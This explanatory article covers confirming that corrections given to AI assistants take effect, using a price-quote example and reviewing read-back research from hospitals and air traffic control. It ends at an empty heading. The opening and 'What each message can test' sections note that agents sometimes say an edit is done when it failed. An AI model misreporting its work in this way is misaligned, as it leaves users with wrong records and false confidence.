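# Confirming that a correction given to an AI assistant was actually applied

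## What it takes for a correction to be applied

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and, in many products, also does work such as editing files or updating business records. Users often have to correct it by telling it that something it did or assumed is wrong and what should replace it. The assistant usually replies with a brief confirmation, such as "Understood" or "I've updated that". How far the user can rely on that confirmation depends on what has to happen after the correction for the work to come out right. Aviation and medicine have long had a similar problem with spoken orders. They address it with closed-loop communication, in which the receiver repeats an order so that the sender can check it.

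Suppose a small company uses an assistant to prepare price quotes. The assistant has drafted one for a new customer, with goods at £2,000, a 15 per cent discount and 20 per cent sales tax, for a total of £2,040. The user writes: "The discount is 12 per cent, not 15, for new customers only. Use that from now on." The user means that new customers get 12 per cent and existing customers pay the list price, starting with the draft on the screen. The draft total should now be £2,112.

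### From the message to next week's quote

A correction has its full effect only if the assistant receives it, understands it, makes the change, updates everything that depends on that change, and retains the correction for later work. Each step involves a different part of the system, and each can fail while the others succeed.

Receiving the correction is the simplest requirement. An assistant is built around a language model, a program that generates text from other text. When the user sends a message, the software around the model puts together the conversation so far (the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the earlier replies and any attached documents), and the model generates the next reply from that text. The assistant has received a correction if the text includes it. A correction may be missing because, for example, the user typed it as a comment in the margin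 of the quote and the software passed on the document without its comments. In a very long conversation, some products also drop or condense the oldest messages to stay within the model's length limit, so a correction can disappear after it arrives. Receiving the new figure does not remove the old one, because the draft with 15 per cent in it is still part of the conversation.

Understanding here means only that the assistant's later output follows the meaning the user intended. The discount message is harder to understand than it looks, because "for new customers only" has two readings. It can mean that new customers get 12 per cent while everyone else stays at 15, or that only new customers get a discount at all. If the user meant the second, an assistant that follows the first will produce a correct quote for a new customer and a wrong one for the next existing customer. "From now on"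 is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether the change applies to a quote that was sent yesterday and that the customer has not yet signed.

Carrying out the correction means changing the work. If the user only wanted the text of a quote in the chat, a new reply with the right text does that. But many assistants are agents, which also act through tools, for example by editing files or changing records. The model generates a request, such as setting a quote's discount field to 12, and other software executes it and adds the result to the conversation. The quote in the sales system is therefore separate from the assistant's statement about it in the chat. If the system rejects the edit because a colleague has the record open, the field still holds 15, but the next reply could still read "Done, the discount is now 12 per cent".

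Everything that depends on the rate also has to change. The discount goes from £300 to £240, which alters the net price, the tax and the total. The covering email may also mention "your 15 per cent discount". Live formulas in a spreadsheet will update some of these figures, but a figure typed in as plain text stays the same until someone or something edits it. A typical failure is a quote that shows a discount of 12 per cent but still gives a total of £2,040, which is £72 too low.

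By saying "from now on", the user asked the assistant to keep the correction. The message remains available within the same conversation, as long as the conversation stays within the length limit. A new conversation normally starts without it. Some assistants have persistent memory, which consists of notes that the assistant stores outside the conversation and can consult in later sessions. If the assistant never writes the note, Monday's quote goes back to 15 per cent. If the note reads "discount is 12 per cent" and omits the restriction, existing customers begin to receive a discount that the company does not offer them.

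An ordinary correction does not retrain the model. The model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that its developer fixed during training, and those numbers stay the same while people talk to it. A developer may separately use conversations to train a later version, but users can't count on that to preserve a particular correction. When an assistant replies "I'll remember that", whether it does depends on the conversation and any notes it has stored.

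### Closed-loop communication

Closed-loop communication comes from military radio, according to StatPearls, an online medical reference work. The sender gives a message to a particular person, by name if possible (the call-out); the receiver confirms it aloud and asks for clarification if necessary (the check-back); and the sender verifies that the receiver has interpreted it correctly (closing the loop). *Closed-loop communication during out-of-hospital resuscitation* (Marzuki, Rohde and colleagues, 2020) gives a textbook example in which a speaker asks John for 20 ml of saline solution, John answers that he will get 20 ml, and the speaker thanks him. According to StatPearls, the evidence that closed-loop communication improves safety is better in aviation than in healthcare.

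Read-back is the more general word for the middle step, in which the receiver repeats the content of a message so that the sender can compare it with what they meant. The clinical terms are check-back and repeat-back. In hearback, the sender listens to the read-back and corrects it if it is wrong. In *Readback / Hearback*, an article for the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, Monan (1991) used "hearback problem" for cases in which pilots read back wrong numbers and air traffic controllers failed to catch them.

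A read-back contains the content of the message, whereas "okay" shows little more than that a message arrived. In *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, Fornander, Garrido Granhagen and colleagues (2024) coded the speech of trauma teams in a Swedish hospital. They counted a reply as a read-back only if it took up the information in the call-out, so a bare "yes" or "no" did not qualify. The standard radio word "roger" means that the speaker has received all of the last transmission, according to the glossary of ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation agency. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines "wilco" as meaning that the speaker has received the message, understands it and will comply. Even so, "wilco" contains no altitude or heading, so the controller has nothing to compare with the instruction. Likewise, an AI assistant that replies "Understood, I'll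 use that from now on" gives the user nothing to compare with the correction.

People can sincerely say they understand something and still be unable to define it correctly. *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication* (Walesby, Stanzani and colleagues, 2025) includes a small survey that asked staff at a British veterinary hospital whether they understood what closed-loop communication was. Of the 33 who responded, 30 said they did. Asked to define it in a sentence, four identified the three stages, and five thought it had to do with closed, yes-or-no questions. The survey was background for a training study, not a test of read-back, but its first question resembles asking for an acknowledgement and its second resembles asking for a read-back. Walesby and colleagues also note that some sources describe only two parts to closed-loop communication.

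The share of instructions that researchers count as closed-loop depends heavily on how they define the term. In recordings of 20 real resuscitations by Edinburgh paramedics, Marzuki and colleagues found 676 instructions, of which only 18 (2.7 per cent) led to all three steps. Another 113 received some verbal reply, often a single word, without a closing step. An earlier study of paediatric intensive care, by Taylor and colleagues, counted 93 per cent of orders as closed-loop, but it accepted "Okay" as enough to close a loop. Marzuki and colleagues saw no verbal evidence that the one-word replies did harm in their recordings, but they object that such a reply leaves it unclear what the person has agreed to.

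A read-back can clarify or challenge an order instead of just repeating it. Marzuki and colleagues reproduce a training example from an Australian trauma guideline in which a doctor asks for a "large-bore IV", a wide intravenous line, and a colleague checks whether that means a 16-gauge one. The doctor can then accept or reject that specific size. In another example they reproduce, from a medical company's newsletter, a doctor orders a milligram of adrenaline for a child, and a nurse asks whether the doctor means 0.1 mg.

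Word-for-word repetition is less useful from an AI assistant than from a pilot. Over a noisy radio, the likeliest fault is mishearing, which repetition can reveal. Typed text seldom arrives garbled, and a language model can easily copy a sentence it has been given. An assistant could repeat "12 per cent, not 15, for new customers only" perfectly and still leave it unclear whether existing customers get a discount. Restating the rule as "New customers get 12 per cent and existing customers get no discount" would show which reading the assistant had taken.

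### What each message can test

Some clinical authors add a fourth step, the completion report, in which the receiver states, after acting, that the task or change is done. In the American Hospital Association's *TeamSTEPPS Pocket Guide* (2024), a handbook for a US team-training programme, a doctor asks a nurse by name for 1 mg of epinephrine, the nurse repeats the drug, dose and route, the doctor confirms, and the nurse then reports that the patient has received it. Fornander and colleagues call this report an "executive confirmation" and allow up to five messages in a loop to include it and any reply. They argue that it is as important to the team as the check that an order was understood. Alexandrino, Martinho and colleagues (2023), in *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma*, also expect the recipient to confirm completion. They compare closed-loop communication with WhatsApp's marks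 for sent, delivered and read messages, none of which shows that the recipient understood the message.

Applied to the discount, the messages bear on the five steps as follows.

| Message | In the discount example | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Call-out | The user's correction | Nothing yet |
| Acknowledgement | "Understood." | Receiving |
| Read-back | "New customers get 12 per cent, existing customers get no discount, and I will start with the open draft." | Receiving and understanding, provided the user compares it with what was meant |
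| Closing the loop | "Yes, that's right." | Nothing further about the assistant; it records that the user has made the comparison |
| Completion report | "The discount in the draft is now 12 per cent, and the total is £2,112." | Carrying out, and carrying through for the items it names, provided the report is true |

The proviso in the last row matters because a user in a chat window often sees only the reply. An agent's completion report is generated text like any other reply, and agents sometimes report changes they have not made. In the medical case, the nurse who reports giving epinephrine has just given it, and the doctor is probably standing close enough to see. Marzuki and colleagues note that visible action can even make the read-back unnecessary. When a paramedic says "Raise his arms" and the arms go up, everyone knows the message got through. The AHA handbook has a self-check called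 STAR (stop, think, act, review), separate from the four-step loop, whose final stage is to confirm that the expected result has occurred.

A completion report is also harder to get right when a correction has to be carried through to other parts of the work. "The patient has received 1 mg" fully describes one act, but "The discount is now 12 per cent" may be true of the field the assistant edited and still mislead the reader about the quote, because the total has not been updated. A report that lists the dependent figures is better, but the assistant can list only those it has found, and it may have missed one in a covering email in another folder.

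The check-back loop has no message to confirm that an instruction is kept. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which helped to develop the TeamSTEPPS programme, defines the check-back in three steps that end with the sender verifying receipt. In an example on AHRQ's *Tool* page on check-backs, a physician telephones an order for amoxicillin, 875 mg every 12 hours for seven days. The nurse enters it in the chart and reads it back, and the physician says "Correct". The loop closes before the patient has swallowed the first dose, and a missed dose on the fifth day would not reopen it. Because the nurse writes the order down before reading it back, a mistake in the entry may be caught. An assistant with persistent memory can do something similar by showing the user the exact note it has stored, so that the user can check whether it includes "new customers only". But the user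 can find out whether the assistant consults the note for next week's quote only by checking that quote.

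## Read-back in hospitals and its effect on errors

Most research on the effects of read-back comes from hospitals. The studies are small, and few compare staff who used read-back with similar staff who did not. Nearly all concern spoken messages, such as a laboratory phoning an urgent result to a ward or a doctor giving an order that someone else writes down or carries out.

### Errors in telephoned results and spoken orders

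Laboratories telephone results that are abnormal enough to need immediate action. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) reports on 822 such calls at three healthcare organisations, in which the person taking the call was asked to repeat the message. The repetitions exposed 29 errors (3.5 per cent), which the callers corrected. Asking for the repetition and hearing it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes of telephone time for each error caught.

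The 3.5 per cent is the share of calls in which the listener got something wrong and the caller noticed. Barenfanger and colleagues had no calls without read-back for comparison, so the figure does not measure how much read-back lowered the error rate. Some of the 29 listeners might have found the mistake anyway when they looked the result up, but a wrong repetition that the caller missed would have counted as a correct call. Physicians had the highest error rate, with 6 errors in 95 calls (6.3 per cent, though the abstract prints 5), but a difference based on six errors could easily be chance.

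Read-back can also expose errors of meaning. The Royal College of Pathologists, a British professional body, describes a telephone call about an urgent kidney biopsy. The pathologist reported that the sample looked worrisome but did not meet the formal criteria for rejection of the kidney. The trainee who took the call was very busy and wrote down "no evidence of rejection". The pathologist asked the trainee to read the note aloud, noticed the mistake and corrected it. The trainee may well have heard every word but left out the qualification, much as an AI assistant might apply the 12 per cent discount but leave out "for new customers only".

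American hospitals follow a rule for spoken orders from the Joint Commission, the body that accredits them. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, the receiver writes down the complete order or enters it into a computer, reads it back and gets confirmation from the person who gave it.

Michael Vossmeyer, a paediatrician at Cincinnati Children's Hospital in Ohio, tried read-back on ward rounds. The evidence is a poster presented at the 2006 meeting of the Pediatric Academic Societies. According to the hospital's press release, *Verbal Medical Order Errors Reduced to Zero*, errors fell from 9.1 per cent of orders to none.

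On these rounds a senior doctor speaks each order in the patient's room and a resident, a doctor in training, enters it into the computer. A senior doctor audited the orders after rounds for five days, without the residents' knowledge, and found errors in 7 of 77. Most were dosing errors that would not have affected safety, but in two cases the resident had entered the wrong drug. Vossmeyer then had the residents read each order back before they left the room, and the senior doctor signed only correct ones. A second five-day audit, also without the residents' knowledge, found no errors in 75 orders. These details come from a news report on the poster, MDedge's *Readback System Eliminates Errors At Ohio Hospital*. The hospital's release gives 70 orders for the first period, but its error rate of 9.1 per cent fits 7 errors in 77 orders, not 70.

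The fall in errors is unlikely to be due to chance. If the seven errors had been distributed at random among the 152 orders, all seven would have been in the first group less than 1 per cent of the time. This calculation treats the errors as independent, although one tired resident can make several. The absence of errors in the other 75 orders does not show that the error rate was zero, since a true rate of 4 per cent would produce no errors in 75 orders about one time in twenty.

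The study's design is a bigger problem than its numbers. The whole ward adopted read-back at once, so other differences between the two periods, such as which residents were on duty, could have contributed to the results. Five days is also too short to show whether the habit would last. Vossmeyer called the study small and said a follow-up was under way to see whether the results were sustainable. The residents may have needed little persuading, because the hospital already required read-back on the telephone, according to Today's Hospitalist's *To prevent ordering errors one hospital is bringing read backs*.

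*Ensuring Accurate, Timely Medication Orders and Reducing Errors* (Mailman, Betcher and Semchuk, 2017) compared rounds with and without read-back over the same months in two intensive care units in Regina, Canada. A doctor wrote down the medication orders from each round, and on some rounds a nurse then read the written orders aloud to the whole team. Mailman, a pharmacist on the units, recorded which orders needed clarifying afterwards. At least one order needed clarifying after 11 of the 52 rounds with read-back (21 per cent) and 55 of the 72 rounds without it (76 per cent). The most errors left by a single round was two with read-back and nine without it.

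This is a large difference, but the senior doctor on each round decided whether to use read-back. Doctors who choose it may be more careful in other ways, or may choose it on calmer days. Rounds with and without read-back did not differ significantly in the number of patients or orders, which makes a difference in workload less likely but does not rule out a difference between doctors. Mailman collected all the data alone, and nobody assessed how serious the errors were. The published median of 0.3 errors per round with read-back must be some other kind of average, because the median of a set of whole numbers is always a whole number or ends in .5.

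Reading the orders back took 34 seconds per patient. A typical round had 42 orders, about six per patient, so read-back for all seven patients took about four minutes. The pharmacist's median time sorting out errors afterwards fell from 8.6 minutes to 1.1. Four minutes for a whole team uses more staff time than the seven and a half minutes saved for one pharmacist, but Mailman and colleagues point out that they did not count the time that nurses, pharmacy staff and others lose over a wrong order.

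Read-back checks a record against what the speaker said, so it gives no protection when the speaker has said the wrong thing. In one case in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a patient received two doses of the antibiotic Zosyn, which staff had taken from a night cabinet after the pharmacy closed. The next day the pharmacy told the nurses that Zosyn is a derivative of penicillin, and the staff stopped it. The patient had no adverse reaction. A nurse could have read back the drug's name correctly without learning that it was a penicillin derivative. The Regina procedure had a better chance of catching such a mistake, because the nurse read the orders to a team that included a pharmacist, and the doctors who introduced it wanted to check whether orders were appropriate as well as accurate.

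### What the listener knows afterwards

A correct repetition shows that a message got through at that moment. In *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises*, Boyd and colleagues (2014) examined whether the listener also ended up knowing the information. They ran 88 simulated emergencies. At the start, they gave recovery-room nurses and anaesthetic assistants several items of information about the patient. When a crisis developed, the staff called an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the case. The researchers used video to note each time someone mentioned an item to the anaesthetist, and whether the anaesthetist read it back, replied in some other way or said nothing.

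Anaesthetists were 8.27 times as likely to know an item they had read back as one they had not responded to, and 3.16 times as likely if they had answered without reading it back. If these multiples are ratios of probabilities, the anaesthetists can have known at most about 12 per cent of the items they did not respond to, since 8.27 times any higher share would exceed 100 per cent. The multiples are more likely to be ratios of odds, which common statistical methods for yes-or-no outcomes produce. In that case, if anaesthetists knew, for example, half of the items they did not respond to, they would have known 76 per cent of those they answered without reading back and 89 per cent of those they read back.

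For an AI assistant, the most important comparison is between a read-back and a bare reply such as "Understood". The multiple for read-back is about 2.6 times the multiple for other replies. But the p-values (below 0.001 for read-back and 0.03 for other replies) come from comparing each with no response, so they don't show whether read-back really did better than a simple reply.

The anaesthetists also chose which items to read back. People are more likely to repeat and remember a fact if they heard it clearly and thought it important, and they cannot repeat one they missed. Reading an item back may therefore have been a sign that the anaesthetist knew it, rather than the cause. That difference matters to someone trying to improve retention, but a sender who only wants to check that a message got through can use read-back either way, provided it is a reliable sign. Among people it probably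 is fairly reliable, because repeating a fact takes some of the attention that remembering it takes. There is less reason to expect that of a language model, which can copy a sentence and then generate work that does not follow it.

### How quickly the team acts

El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues (2017), in *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation*, measured how quickly trauma teams completed spoken orders. They filmed all 89 trauma cases at a children's trauma centre in the New York area from January to September 2016. Team leaders gave 387 spoken orders in these cases. Two reviewers noted whether each order was audible, whether the leader directed it to someone, whether that person checked it back and how long the task took. Teams closed the loop on 101 orders (26.1 per cent) and tended to finish those sooner (hazard ratio 3.6, 95 per cent confidence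 interval 2.5 to 5.3).

The hazard ratio here compares the rates at which the team completes closed-loop and open-loop orders that are still waiting. If at some moment the team is completing 1 in 100 of the waiting open-loop orders every second, it is completing about 3.6 in 100 of the waiting closed-loop ones. El-Shafy and colleagues describe this as completing orders "3.6 times sooner", which is slightly different, because the ratio applies to rates and not to waiting times. If one order of each kind were given at the same moment, the closed-loop one would finish first about 78 per cent of the time (3.6 divided by 4.6), with a range of 71 to 84 per cent across the confidence interval. This assumes that the ratio stays the same however long the orders have been waiting.

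*Team leader communication in ad hoc teams*, a systematic review by Aaberg, Johannesen and colleagues (2025), reports that closed-loop orders for drugs, intravenous lines and laboratory tests took significantly less time, but the difference for intravenous fluids was not significant.

El-Shafy and colleagues observed the teams without assigning anyone to close loops, so the closed-loop orders may have differed from the others before anyone repeated them. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* (Ryan, Williams and colleagues, 2025) quotes the study's definition, which required a closed-loop order to be audible, directed to a team member, checked back by that person and acknowledged by the leader. All 101 closed-loop orders therefore had a particular recipient, but at most 25 of the 286 open-loop orders did, because leaders directed only 126 orders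 to anyone. So the study largely compares orders that one person knew to be theirs with orders that anyone might have left to someone else. Choosing a recipient could account for much of the closed-loop orders' speed, whether or not the recipient repeated anything.

Nurses would also be more likely to both answer and act promptly when the task was simple and their hands were free. In some cases, a nurse who already had the drug drawn up may have confirmed the order while giving it, so the action led to the answer. El-Shafy and colleagues found that neither advance notice from the ambulance crew (hazard ratio 1.1) nor the level of the emergency call-out (1.3) had a significant effect on speed, but neither is a measure of how busy the nurse was. To isolate the effect of closing the loop, researchers would have to randomly assign some teams to close every loop and let the others communicate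 as they usually do.

Aaberg and colleagues found eight observational studies of how leaders' communication relates to the performance of emergency teams. They conclude that closed loops and related habits "positively impacted" performance, which is a stronger claim than observational studies can support. One of the eight, by Härgestam and colleagues (2016), used simulations with 16 Swedish trauma teams. The hazard ratio for deciding on surgery within 15 minutes was 3.88 when leaders used closed loops, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 14.69, so the true effect could be close to nothing or more than tenfold. Other studies in the review measured quite different behaviour, such as how often the leader volunteered information, so Aaberg and colleagues could not combine the results into one estimate.

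### Randomised trials of training

Randomised trials of closed-loop communication exist, but they test how to teach it. Aas (2024), in a master's thesis at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, screened 1,493 records for randomised trials of closed-loop training and found four, with 197 participants in total. All four compared simulation training with and without a blindfold. Walesby and colleagues explain that a blindfolded team leader has to rely on spoken cues.

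Most of the trials found that the blindfolded groups used closed-loop communication more often, although one found no significant difference. Aas rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, the bottom grade on the scale systematic reviewers commonly use, so the true effect may well be substantially different. Three of the four trials had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Two trials found significantly fewer communication errors after blindfold training. Task performance showed no statistically significant improvement, apart from some sign of better non-clinical skills among team leaders.

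These results weakly support blindfolds and are hardly evidence against read-back. People in the comparison groups closed loops too. If closing a loop does speed up a task, this kind of trial can detect the benefit only through the extra loops that the blindfold produces. With 197 people divided among four trials, the benefit would have to be large to show up.

Walesby and colleagues ran a similar trial with ten veterinary teams, each of which resuscitated a model dog in four scenarios. In six of the teams, the leader wore a blindfold for the third scenario only. The researchers counted closed loops in the five-minute scenarios before and after it. The median rose from 5.5 to 9.5 loops in the blindfold teams and from 5 to 6.5 in the other four. The difference after the blindfold was statistically significant.

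The blindfold teams did not start chest compressions or breaths significantly sooner. These times are poor measures of communication, and Walesby and colleagues themselves call them crude. In the final scenario, teams began compressions after about four to six seconds on average, which leaves little time for read-back. The monitor also showed a stopped heart throughout, whatever the team did, so better communication could not have improved the simulated patient's outcome. *Blindfolding Improves Communication in Inexperienced Residents Undergoing ACLS Training*, by Scicchitano, Stark and colleagues, examined speech patterns and confidence in resuscitation among newly qualified doctors trained in the same way.

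### How often teams close the loop

Staff rarely close the loop in emergencies, even after training. In the Edinburgh recordings by Marzuki and colleagues, the lead paramedics had learned closed-loop communication, yet only 2.7 per cent of instructions led to all three steps. About four in five instructions (545 of 676) got no spoken response. The wording of an instruction seemed to matter. People answered 19 per cent of instructions overall, but 32 per cent of those that included a name, 42 per cent of those phrased as a question and 11 of the 19 that had both. With so few cases, the result for the combination is suggestive at best. Marzuki and colleagues also cite a 2013 Swedish study in which training sessions opened with a video urging teams to close the loop, yet only 14 per cent of call-outs led to a closed loop.

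People may use read-back more when they know that someone is assessing them. Fornander and colleagues compared four real trauma cases with four simulated ones in the same Swedish emergency room. Closed-loop communication made up 3.6 per cent of everything the teams said in the real cases and 7.7 per cent in the simulations. The gap was wider for talk about tasks, at 2.0 per cent in the real cases and 9.6 per cent in the simulations. They suggest that the simulated cases may have been more intense, or that the participants did more of what they thought observers wanted to see. These percentages are much lower than the 26 per cent that El-Shafy and colleagues found, partly because they are shares of all utterances, including questions and remarks that needed no read-back. Most of the confirmations in the Swedish recordings were a plain "yes" or "OK".

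Check-backs appear to be more common after drug orders than after fluid orders or task assignments, according to two earlier studies that Fornander and colleagues cite. In one of them, *Closed-loop communication in interprofessional emergency teams*, Gjøvikli and Valeberg (2023) observed anaesthesia staff during real emergencies. It makes sense for people to save read-back for messages that contain a number, where a small slip can be serious.

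The highest recent read-back rate comes from Ryan and colleagues, who observed 186 spoken orders for drugs and blood in a Milwaukee hospital's trauma bays between 2020 and 2021. Nurses repeated back 73.5 per cent of the drug orders and 13 of the 21 blood orders. Ryan and colleagues counted any audible repetition as a closed loop, even if the leader did not acknowledge it.

The orders were often incomplete. Only 14.1 per cent of the drug orders included the drug's name, dose and route (into a vein or a muscle, for example). A leader might say "Give another 50 mcg" and leave the team to work out which drug. The observers began recording units partway through the study, and only four of the 100 orders they checked for units included one. None of the 21 blood orders included both the product and the blood type, and 11 included neither, as in "Hang a unit of blood".

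A nurse who reads back an order for "a unit of blood" has repeated the whole order without establishing which blood to use. An accident of this kind prompted the study. A young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive blood after an incomplete order, a mistake that can endanger a later pregnancy. To prevent the accident, the nurse would have had to add the missing detail or ask for it.

Some read-backs also came too late. The observers recorded the timing for 60 orders, and in 34 of them the nurse repeated the order only after giving the drug or the blood, so the read-back just reported that the order had been carried out. Ryan and colleagues recommend repeating the order before acting and confirming again afterwards, but they did not see any nurse do both.

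Low use of read-back does not seem to come from doubts about the method. For *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery* (2012), Prabhakar, Cooper and colleagues surveyed 180 surgical and anaesthetic staff at a Denver hospital, and 92 replied. Of those, 83.7 per cent agreed that read-back would significantly reduce errors in spoken communication and improve safety. About 62 per cent saw lack of time as a significant barrier, and 65 per cent thought surgical staff already used read-backs appropriately, although the hospital then used them only for critical test results. The survey measured only what staff believed, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. In the studies that timed it, read-back took 12.8 seconds per telephone call, 34 seconds per intensive care patient and less than 90 seconds per visit to a child's room. Even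 a few seconds may matter in a resuscitation, and Marzuki and colleagues doubt that the full three-step loop is worth the time there.

### Caught errors, knowledge, speed and harm

The studies measured different outcomes, and success on one does not guarantee success on another.

| Outcome | Studies | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Message errors caught or avoided | Barenfanger and colleagues | Nothing; every call included read-back |
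| | Cincinnati Children's | The same ward before and after |
| | Mailman and colleagues | Rounds on which the doctor did or did not choose read-back |
| Information known | Boyd and colleagues | Items that anaesthetists did or did not choose to read back |
| Time to a decision or completed task | El-Shafy and colleagues; Härgestam and colleagues | Teams' own use of closed loops |
| Patient harm | None of these | |

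The best-supported conclusion is that read-back exposes some errors in messages. Barenfanger and colleagues could show this without a comparison group because each of the 29 errors was discovered when a listener repeated the message incorrectly. It is less certain how much read-back reduces the number of errors that remain, since the evidence comes from one before-and-after study and one study in which doctors chose when to use it. The evidence that read-back improves knowledge or speed is weaker still, because people's own choices may explain the difference. Speed also doesn't measure accuracy, since a team that promptly gave the wrong dose would still score well on time to completion.

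None of these studies measured whether read-back reduced harm to patients. Most of the errors in Cincinnati would not have affected safety, and Mailman and colleagues did not grade the errors they found by severity. Ryan and colleagues recorded no further serious events during trauma resuscitations in their study period, but they had not introduced any change that could explain this. Serious harm from a misunderstood order is rare, so detecting a reduction would take far more orders than the 152 covered by the Cincinnati audits. If one order in 1,000 harmed a patient and read-back halved the risk, a trial would need roughly 47,000 orders in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance.

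Someone can also read an order back correctly and then carry it out wrongly. Prabhakar and colleagues note that this is a recurring error in aviation cockpits. None of the hospital studies in the table reports how often it happened, which is what a user would most want to know when an AI assistant restates a correction.

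## Whether the sender notices a wrong read-back

When a read-back is wrong, the sender has to notice the difference and correct it, or the receiver will act on the wrong message. None of the hospital studies counted the wrong read-backs that senders missed. Air traffic control is a better place to look, because controllers give instructions by radio all day and the authorities record them. A controller assigns an aircraft a heading, altitude, speed, runway or new radio frequency, and the pilot repeats it. Analysts can later compare the two on the recording and see whether the controller corrected any difference.

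### Counting errors on tape

For *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1994), Kim Cardosi, a researcher at the US Department of Transportation, had a former controller and two pilots review 48 hours of control tower recordings from ten airports. They found 19 wrong read-backs in response to 8,444 messages of substance, such as clearances to land. Controllers missed seven of the 19 (37 per cent). Pilots gave a full or partial read-back to about 65 per cent of the messages, so roughly 0.35 per cent of read-backs were wrong. They answered nearly all the other messages with a bare acknowledgement or a click of the microphone.

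*Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) brings together results showing that the share of errors controllers corrected depended on the type of control.

| Type of control | Wrong read-backs corrected | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| En route, between airports | 89% | 11% |
| Tower, runways | 63% | 37% |
| Approach control, around airports | 60% | 40% |
| Tower, taxiing aircraft | 50% | 50% |

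Later researchers quote a figure of 40 per cent uncorrected, which matches the result for approach control. The unweighted average of the four studies is 34 per cent. All four found few wrong read-backs, so the percentages are imprecise. Runway controllers missed seven out of 19, which means their true share could be anywhere from about 16 to 62 per cent.

*The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) reported much worse figures a decade later, from about 50 hours of tape at five of the busiest American approach control centres. Pilots gave a faulty read-back to 688 of 11,159 transmissions (6 per cent). These read-backs contained 723 errors, and controllers did not correct 665 of them (92 per cent).

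Most of the difference in the error rate probably comes from the scoring. Prinzo and colleagues judged read-backs against the standard wording in the FAA's handbook for controllers, so a missing word or digit could count as an error. For example, if the controller said "one seven zero knots" and the pilot answered "seventy knots", that was an error. Omissions accounted for 64 per cent of errors. Under a looser rule that allowed partly repeated numbers and some missing words, the error rate fell to 1.3 per cent, only 0.3 percentage points above the rate on the approach-control tapes of the 1990s. The earlier researchers did not describe their criteria, so nobody can match the two methods exactly.

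The scoring explains less of the gap in corrections. Controllers corrected only 8 of the 461 omissions, and many of the others were probably harmless. According to Prinzo and colleagues, people who sit with controllers commonly hear them whisper "close enough" after a faulty read-back. But without the omissions, controllers corrected only 50 of the remaining 262 errors (19 per cent). When the pilot gave a wrong number, they corrected 38 of 128 (30 per cent), far below the 1990s rate of 60 per cent.

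Controllers probably left some of these errors uncorrected on purpose. They corrected both pilots who read back the wrong runway, but only 4 of the 13 who read back the wrong altitude. Controllers can see an aircraft's altitude on their screens, so they may have chosen to watch it and step in later if necessary. Nobody can tell from a tape whether a controller missed an error or heard it and let it go. The later study also covered only the busiest periods, while the earlier ones included moderate traffic.

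The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In a follow-up study of traffic between airports, *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) classed about 71 per cent of pilots' responses as faulty. Nearly all of those had only left something out. In 4 per cent of responses, the pilot had replaced part of the instruction with something else or put it in the wrong order.

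### Long messages

Pilots generally make more errors when a controller puts more into one message. On the 2006 approach-control tapes, they gave a faulty read-back to 3.8 per cent of messages about one topic, such as a heading, 6.1 per cent of those with two topics, 8.5 per cent with three and 25.7 per cent with four. The strict scoring explains some of this increase, since a longer message has more words to leave out. The 2009 study found more substitutions and more omissions in longer messages, and recommended putting no more than three topics in a transmission.

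The pattern was similar in earlier en route tapes, where messages with five or more pieces of information were only 4 per cent of the total but led to 26 per cent of the wrong read-backs. In the tower study, however, length made little difference, and pilots made no errors on messages with nine or more pieces. Cardosi suggests that pilots who know an airport can predict much of a long instruction, so they have less to remember.

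The sender's speaking speed also matters. In a laboratory study that Cardosi and colleagues describe, the same controller gave the same complex instructions at two speeds. Pilots made a read-back error or asked for a repeat on 5 per cent of the instructions at 156 words a minute and 12 per cent at 210.

These results concern the pilot's side of the exchange and don't show whether controllers find a long read-back harder to check. One controller's account suggests how it could be. A pilot told to climb to 10,000 feet and turn on leaving 3,000 read back 13,000 and 2,000. The controllers caught the wrong turning altitude but missed the wrong climb altitude in the same sentence.

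### Hearing what one expects

People tend to hear what they expect to hear. In one exchange on the tower tapes, a controller told a pilot to change runway and land on 16 left, with a pause before the words "change runway". The pilot read back 16 right. Controllers do this too. More than 99 per cent of the read-backs they hear are correct, so they expect the next one to be correct. They are also often planning their next instruction while they listen.

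Researchers can't tell from a tape what someone expected to hear, so Cardosi, Falzarano and Han studied 386 accounts that pilots and controllers sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. People report mainly the errors that had consequences, and they write from memory, so the accounts are better evidence of how errors happen than of how often. About 13 per cent of the accounts mentioned a pilot's expectations. One pilot wrote that after 27 years of flying it was becoming easier to hear things in a clearance that were not there.

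The sender can also make the original mistake. In 73 of the errors in these accounts, a controller said something unintended or overlooked a problem in what the pilot planned to do. Typically, the pilot repeated the wrong instruction correctly and the controller did not notice. Cardosi and colleagues call this a "hearback Type II" error. One controller gave a heading of 200 degrees instead of 50 and missed it when the pilot read it back. Another cleared an aircraft to 24,000 feet while believing the instruction was 28,000. These controllers apparently heard what they had meant to say.

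A read-back can also fit two meanings. A busy controller told a pilot to turn left to a heading of 270 degrees, and the pilot answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller took both numbers as headings, but the pilot meant altitudes and descended from 31,000 feet towards 27,000, coming too close to another aircraft. Cardosi and colleagues therefore advise pilots to say whether each number is a heading, altitude or speed. They also advise controllers to check read-backs against their written notes on the flight, which are less likely than memory to shift towards what the controller expects. This check fails if the notes are wrong, as one controller's were.

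### How many misunderstandings survive

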